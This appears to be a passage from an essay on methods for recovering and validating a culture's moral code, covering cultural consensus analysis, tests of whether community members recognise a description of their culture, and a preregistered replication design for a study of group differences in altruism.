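Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each answer 100 questions of the form "Would people here say it is wrong to do this?" Ana and Ben agree on 77, Ana and Carl on 68, and Ben and Carl on 62. The products of their competences are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. We can solve for Ana's:

$$D_{\text{Ana}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.36}{0.24}} = 0.9$$

The same calculation gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Carl. Including lucky guesses, the three answer correctly 95%, 80% and 70% of the time.

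Now suppose Ana says people would consider it wrong to sell a gift, while Ben and Carl say people wouldn't. If the shared answer is "wrong", the probability of these replies is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057. If it is "not wrong", the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028. With no other information, Ana has a 67% chance of being right, even though she is outvoted.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Its estimates of the students' competence, made without the answer key, correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the key. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four students, two of whom knew little, it recovered 37.

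An analyst could use this method to build a substitute for the missing answer key. A recovered code implies many concrete judgments, such as whether people would think it worse to ignore a hungry stranger or to defy the village elder. Members of the culture could answer the same questions without seeing the code. If the code contradicted answers that the method had established with high confidence, the analyst would have to reject or revise the code.

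The method's main limitation is that it finds what people agree on, so it can't correct an error that most of them share. The one answer it got wrong with 41 students was the name of the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of them incorrectly believed was Burton. If we had asked the men in Riyadh whether other men would accept women working outside the home, the method might have returned their shared misperception with high confidence. Asking each man for his own opinion would avoid this, but Romney and colleagues designed the model for shared knowledge, not personal preferences. A man who gave a dissenting opinion would wrongly appear to know little about his culture.

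The method checks whether people share a single set of answers. It uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds common patterns in how often people agree. If they share one set of answers, the largest pattern should be several times as large as the next. For the students, it was about five times as large. But a village could pass this check and still disagree about something important. If two equal halves of a village agree on 90% of the questions and give opposite answers to the other 10%, the largest pattern will be about nine times as large as the next. The questions that divide them may be the ones that matter most, so the analyst should examine each one separately.

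### Who can accept or reject a description of a culture?

The most demanding test is to show the finished code to the people it describes. A list of weights would mean little to most of them, so the analyst should translate it into judgments about familiar situations. Asking "Is this your culture?" would be too lenient a test, because people may agree out of politeness or because the description is flattering.

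A better design would show each member two equally flattering descriptions of their group's code, the recovered one and one the researchers had altered, and ask which describes their group. If 50 members chose at random, about 25 would pick the right one, and 32 or more would do so only about 3% of the time. If members can't recognise their own code, the recovered code either misses what is distinctive about the group or describes it in terms they don't use.

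Members can speak with more authority about some parts of the description than about others. Each person is the best, though not infallible, source on what they approve of. But members have no special authority on how often people share food, which they may misjudge as badly as outsiders do. A village council that rejects a finding of widespread theft from fishing traps hasn't refuted it. If the same council says that nobody considers the lagoon forbidden anymore, the analyst should take that seriously and ask the rest of the village.

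Leaders may also want to present one official version of the culture. An analyst who treats their judgement as final could leave the views of women, young people or dissenters out of the code. Asking these groups separately would show whether they recognise the same description. Checking the code is harder for a category as broad as "Latino", which has no council to consult. Participants can judge whether a description fits the people they know, but no small group of them can approve it for everyone.

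Members may also accept that a description is accurate and still object to its use in an AI system. They might say that people do favour their relatives but that a public service shouldn't. Accuracy is a question of evidence, which outsiders can also help provide. But the people who would have to live with the system, including those with minority views, should decide whether it acts on the code.

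### A study that the altruism claim could fail

Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White participants play "Keep or Donate" as the next experiment. A good version would recruit new people, since the researchers collected the original data between November 2021 and September 2022. It would also use real money and test more than the order of the two groups.

The new samples should be better matched, with the same mix of sex, age and gaming experience. The original groups had almost the same average age, but the White group had a much larger share of women. Political views also differed, with 41% of White participants in the centre compared with 21% of Latino participants. Politics may be part of the cultural difference, so the researchers should report the results both with and without adjusting for it.

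The study also needs more people. The researchers calculated their original sample size from the effect in their first 100 participants, and estimates from small samples are often imprecise. If the true difference were 0.4 standard deviations, about 130 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting it. But if a third of that difference came from the groups' unequal shares of women, detecting the rest with the same probability would take about 300 in each group.

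Each participant would complete five parts, with the questions on a different day so that they don't influence the games:

- a practice round of the cooking game alone, to measure speed
- the cooking game, with partners who need help to different degrees
- "Keep or Donate", with another person
- a second altruism task that involves no onions or money, such as staying ten minutes longer to do dull work that would otherwise fall to someone else
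- questions about whether the better-off player ought to help, how many others in their group would agree, and whether they believed their partners were real people

The researchers would publish the learned reward functions, the planned analysis and the results that count as failure before recruiting anyone. Falling short of statistical significance shouldn't count as failure, because a small study can miss a real difference. They could instead decide that a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations is too small to support the claim. If the groups didn't differ, a study with 300 people in each group would have about a 79% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.2 or more.

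| Result that would count as failure | Claim it would refute |
|---|---|
| The data rule out Latino participants donating more by 0.2 standard deviations or more | The learned group difference carries over to a new task |
| The White-trained function predicts Latino participants' donations at least as well as the Latino-trained one | The program learned something specific to each group |
| People give as readily to a partner with ten units as to one with none | The learned reward captures what people care about |
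| The difference falls below 0.2 among people of the same sex and similar speed | The difference between the groups is cultural |
| People who think one ought to help are no more likely to do so | The learned reward reflects a moral standard |
| Donations don't predict who stays to do the dull work | The learned reward measures altruism in general |

The last two rows need the same kind of threshold, set low enough to allow for the noise in a single act of helping.

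If the predictions failed, the reward functions learned from the cooking game might be wrong, or it might be a mistake to treat an onion in the pot as equivalent to money in the bank. To narrow down the cause, the researchers could fit a new reward function of the same form to half of the participants' donations and use it to predict the other half. If it predicted well, the form would be adequate and the problem would lie in the transfer from the cooking game. If it also predicted badly, changing the weights would not help, because people would be responding to something the function leaves out, such as how unequal the two balances are.
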